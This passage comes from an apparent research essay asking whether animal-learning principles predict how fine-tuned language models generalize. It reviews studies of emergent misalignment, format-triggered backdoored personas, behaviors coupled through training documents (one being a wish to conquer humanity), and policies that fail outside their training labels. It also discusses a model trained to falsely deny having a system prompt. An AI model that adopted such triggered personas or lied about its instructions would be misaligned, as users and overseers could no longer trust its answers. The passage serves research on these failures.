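The first factor on the right is how well the character explains the training replies, and the second is how probable the character was beforehand. Ordinary text contains many 19th-century speakers, but none who sound that way only when naming birds. Suppose the broad character is initially 1,000 times as probable as the narrow one. The bird examples don't change that ratio, because both characters would give the old names. Narrow solutions may also be harder for a network to reach. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* cites a study in which narrow forms of misalignment needed larger weight changes than broad ones to fit the data equally well, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a similar finding that the broad solution is more stable.

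Suppose we add contrast examples, in which the model answers other questions in a modern way, and the broad character is half as likely as the narrow one to give each answer. Each example then halves the ratio. After ten examples the two characters are about equally probable, and after twenty the narrow one is about 1,000 times as probable. Adding multiplication problems wouldn't change the ratio, because both characters would give the same answers.

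An experiment with the Hitler persona fits this reasoning. Betley, Cocola and colleagues put only the biographical examples in a distinctive format and made 97% of the data ordinary, well-behaved examples. The persona then appeared only when the format was present. Discrimination training can evidently confine a whole inferred character to one context, although later tests by Dubiński and colleagues show that behavior confined this way can still appear elsewhere.

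### Behaviors that documents tie together

If training selects a character, what the model has read about that character should determine which other behaviors the model shows. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with three invented characters. For each, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents describing the character as having two behaviors, mixed with ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behavior.

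After the documents alone, the model never or almost never showed either behavior. After fine-tuning alone, it showed only the first. After both, it also showed the second, in 23% to 93% of replies across the three characters and two models. The researchers call this link between behaviors a behavioral coupling.

They also tried prompting the model for the first behavior instead of training it. In another test, they added documents about another character that had both the second behavior and a third. No document mentioned the first and third behaviors together.

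| First behavior | Second behavior | Second behavior, when prompted for the first | Third behavior, after training the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 56% | 100% |
| Is interested in quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | 47% | 71% |
| Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages human friendships | 45% | 64% |

The third behavior in the last row was recommending whisky. A developer who only wanted playful science lessons would have been unlikely to guess that.

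The couplings were selective. When the model was trained to like eagles or to be interested in chemistry, it showed the second behavior in at most 10% of replies. But some of this selectivity was written into the documents. The instructions for generating the owl documents specified that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Real text rarely states such links so explicitly, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether couplings form the same way during ordinary large-scale training.

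Language models may learn from text which traits tend to go together, which could explain the warmth experiment. If stories and advice columns often describe warm people as reluctant to contradict anyone, training a model for warmth would also make it agree more. Pigeons don't learn from text, so their training has no comparable effect. Hahm and colleagues completely blocked the second behavior by training the model against it before the final fine-tuning, but this method requires knowing in advance what that behavior is.

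### What a single character leaves out

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and there are good reasons for doubt. In Hunter and colleagues' study of 24 traits, training models to be cooperative increased their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations and made them less agreeable. Among people, those who are more cooperative tend to be more agreeable and to comply less with harmful requests.

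Much of the spread in that study also had little to do with what the training taught. The researchers could predict how training one trait would change another by taking the second trait's average change across all the other training runs. These predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.58, well above the correlation for predictions based on human personality. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average changes pointed strongly toward the model as it was before its assistant training. A character inferred from the training data should depend on that data, so a shift that occurs regardless of the data needs another explanation. Hunter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning partly undoes earlier training.

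"The evil assistant" also covers more than one pattern of misbehavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehavior in eight models after training on 13 data sets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

Some of the evidence is also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared and the model became misaligned again, so the apparent change in its character was partly a response to length.

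Finally, similarity between contexts has repeatedly predicted where a behavior spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They trained models to misbehave in one of the 12 combinations and tested them in all 12. Misalignment usually spread most to prompts with the same task, while the subject mattered less. It also spread strongly between advising and tutoring, which both involve telling the user what to do.

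A repeat of the experiment used artificial sequences in which the "misaligned" answer was an arbitrary alternative, such as the first item instead of the last. The small model had not been trained on natural language, so it had no human-like personas to draw on. The alternative answer still spread, and it spread more to tasks and subjects that were more similar to those in training. The model may have learned a general switch between the two kinds of answer, but this pattern doesn't require a human-like persona.

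Which weights are trained also matters. In all ten pairs of topics that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, unsafe advice spread less steeply when they trained late layers instead of early ones. The training data were the same in both cases, and so was whatever they implied about a character.

### Demonstrations and instructions

Models are often shown the right answer instead of earning a reward, but prediction errors drive learning from demonstrations too, so this difference doesn't undermine the premise about error correction.

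The effects of training on demonstrations spread differently from those of reinforcement learning. Hunter and colleagues used each method to strengthen the same traits, and the resulting patterns of change correlated at only 0.42. The patterns were more similar across different models trained by the same method. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because the two methods also used different text. Another model had written most of the demonstrations, so they carried its habits as well as the intended trait, while reinforcement learning used replies the model had written itself. Either way, experiments in which pigeons worked for grain are a better guide to reinforcement learning than to training on demonstrations.

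A larger difference is that language models, unlike pigeons, can learn a behavior from a description of it. In an experiment described by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When a prompt told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although its training included no demonstrations of Pangolin doing so.

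The wording of a prompt also changes what a model learns from the reply it is trained on. Marks and colleagues compare inoculation prompting to a school play. A child praised for playing a bully learns to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully. Blocking explains the same results without referring to character, and the two explanations often make the same predictions.

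The animal-learning and persona accounts differ on whether the wording of a refusal matters. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt private. The model could reply that it has no system prompt, or that it can't discuss it. Both replies withhold the information, and a trainer counting only disclosures would reward them equally. The persona account predicts that rewarding the first reply, which is false, will also make the model more willing to lie. If so, trainers should check that the refusals in their contrast pairs are honest, as well as that they occur in the right contexts.

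### Choosing between existing policies

Training may also work by changing which of several existing behaviors a model shows. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model in which this clearly happens. They taught a small Gemma model to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly when a question is labeled A and refuses when it is labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. Each reply begins with the character's name, and before further training the model chose each name about half the time.

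The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labeled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. By contrast, a bird rewarded for pecking at one color would probably also peck more at a nearly identical color.

The mathematics is simple if the characters themselves never change. Let wᵢ be the probability of choosing character i and rᵢ its average reward. Each character has a score, ηᵢ, that sets its probability, and training changes the score at the rate

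wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward over all the characters, weighted by their probabilities. If Alice is right 60% of the time on A and Bob never is, the average is 0.30 when both are equally likely. Alice's score rises, Bob's falls, and the model ends up always answering as Alice. Its accuracy on A should double to 0.60, as it did in preliminary runs that measured accuracy with random sampling. On B, Alice refuses.

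The problem can persist through repeated training, as a version with year labels shows. The model could adopt a character that answered questions labeled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on questions labeled 2025, and then on questions labeled 2026, stopped the refusals for each year in turn, but the model still refused every question labeled 2027.

Barzdukas and colleagues call their setup deliberately simple and say it may not resemble natural failures. They built Alice's refusals into the model before rewarding anything. The result shows that a model can perform well in training while its performance collapses elsewhere, but not how often this happens.

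It is also closer to animal learning than it first appears. The bracketed term, reward minus expected reward, is another measure of surprise. The choice of Alice's name did spread from A to B, as similarity predicts. Once the reply began with that name, the earlier training determined the rest, so a trainer who measured only the final answers would miss what had generalized.

### Categories, rules and error correction

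One defense of the comparison is that people and animals don't always follow smooth gradients either. In the experiments on peak shift, some volunteers learned the rule "bluer means right" and kept responding at the far end of the scale. If people can infer a rule like that, a model that infers "the speaker is Victorian" is still learning as animals do, though not as pigeons learn about wavelengths.

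Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, can generalize in either way. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave small transformers items with two features. A with X and A with W had one label, and B with W had another. They then tested B with X, which is equally similar to A with X and to B with W. Networks that learned the items through training always gave it B's label, as if only the first feature mattered. Networks that saw the items in the prompt chose each label equally often.

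Error correction alone can produce the first result. If the strengths of features add up, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and training has removed all errors, then X and W must be equally strong, because A gets the same label with either. B must therefore get the same response with X as with W. The apparent rule comes from competition between features, and the calculation doesn't require those features to lie on a physical scale, so "sounds Victorian" could be a feature just as well as "looks green".

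This reply saves the theory, but if we can add a feature whenever a result surprises us, error correction can fit any result and therefore predicts nothing. To test the theory, we have to identify the features before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) took a step in that direction. They found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow training could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

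### Predictions that survive

The objections do different amounts of damage to different predictions.

| Prediction from animal research | If spread follows a character | If words change what a reply teaches | If training selects a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without contrast examples, a behavior spreads | Survives | Survives, unless the prompt gives a reason for the behavior | Survives for the choice of policy |
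| Contrast examples narrow it | Survives | Survives if the replies imply nothing unwanted | Survives if some available policy fits both sides |
| The closest contrast examples work best | Survives only if they tell the characters apart | Survives | Untested |
| Responding falls off smoothly with distance | Fails for distance in topic | Fails if a few words can reverse the behavior | Fails |
| Peak shift occurs | Doubtful | Untested | Doubtful |

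Some behaviors easily meet the condition about available policies. Many people joke at parties but not at funerals, so a model has probably already learned to imitate such people, and a few contrast examples may be enough to select that behavior. Ordinary text has no examples of a character who jokes only under one particular system prompt. Zhao and colleagues' penalty shows that training can still create that boundary, but it may take more than a few contrast examples.

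Fine-tuned models may not show peak shift, in which responses are strongest slightly past the rewarded example, on the side away from the unrewarded one, and then weaken. If fine-tuning selects a character, such as someone who laughs at small misfortunes, that character could work like a rule, and the model would keep joking as users become more playful.

The most important question for trainers is how closely contrast examples need to resemble the prompts meant to trigger the behavior, and existing experiments can't settle it. Xue and colleagues' harmless requests about filing cabinets resembled the harmful ones, but they also distinguished a character who refuses anything suspicious from one who refuses only harm. The bird experiment would allow a cleaner test. One set of contrast examples could ask for species of fish whose names have not changed since 1880, and another could ask about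 smartphones. The fish examples should do more to confine the old-fashioned manner to birds if similarity between prompts matters most, while the smartphone examples should do more if the model is inferring a speaker.
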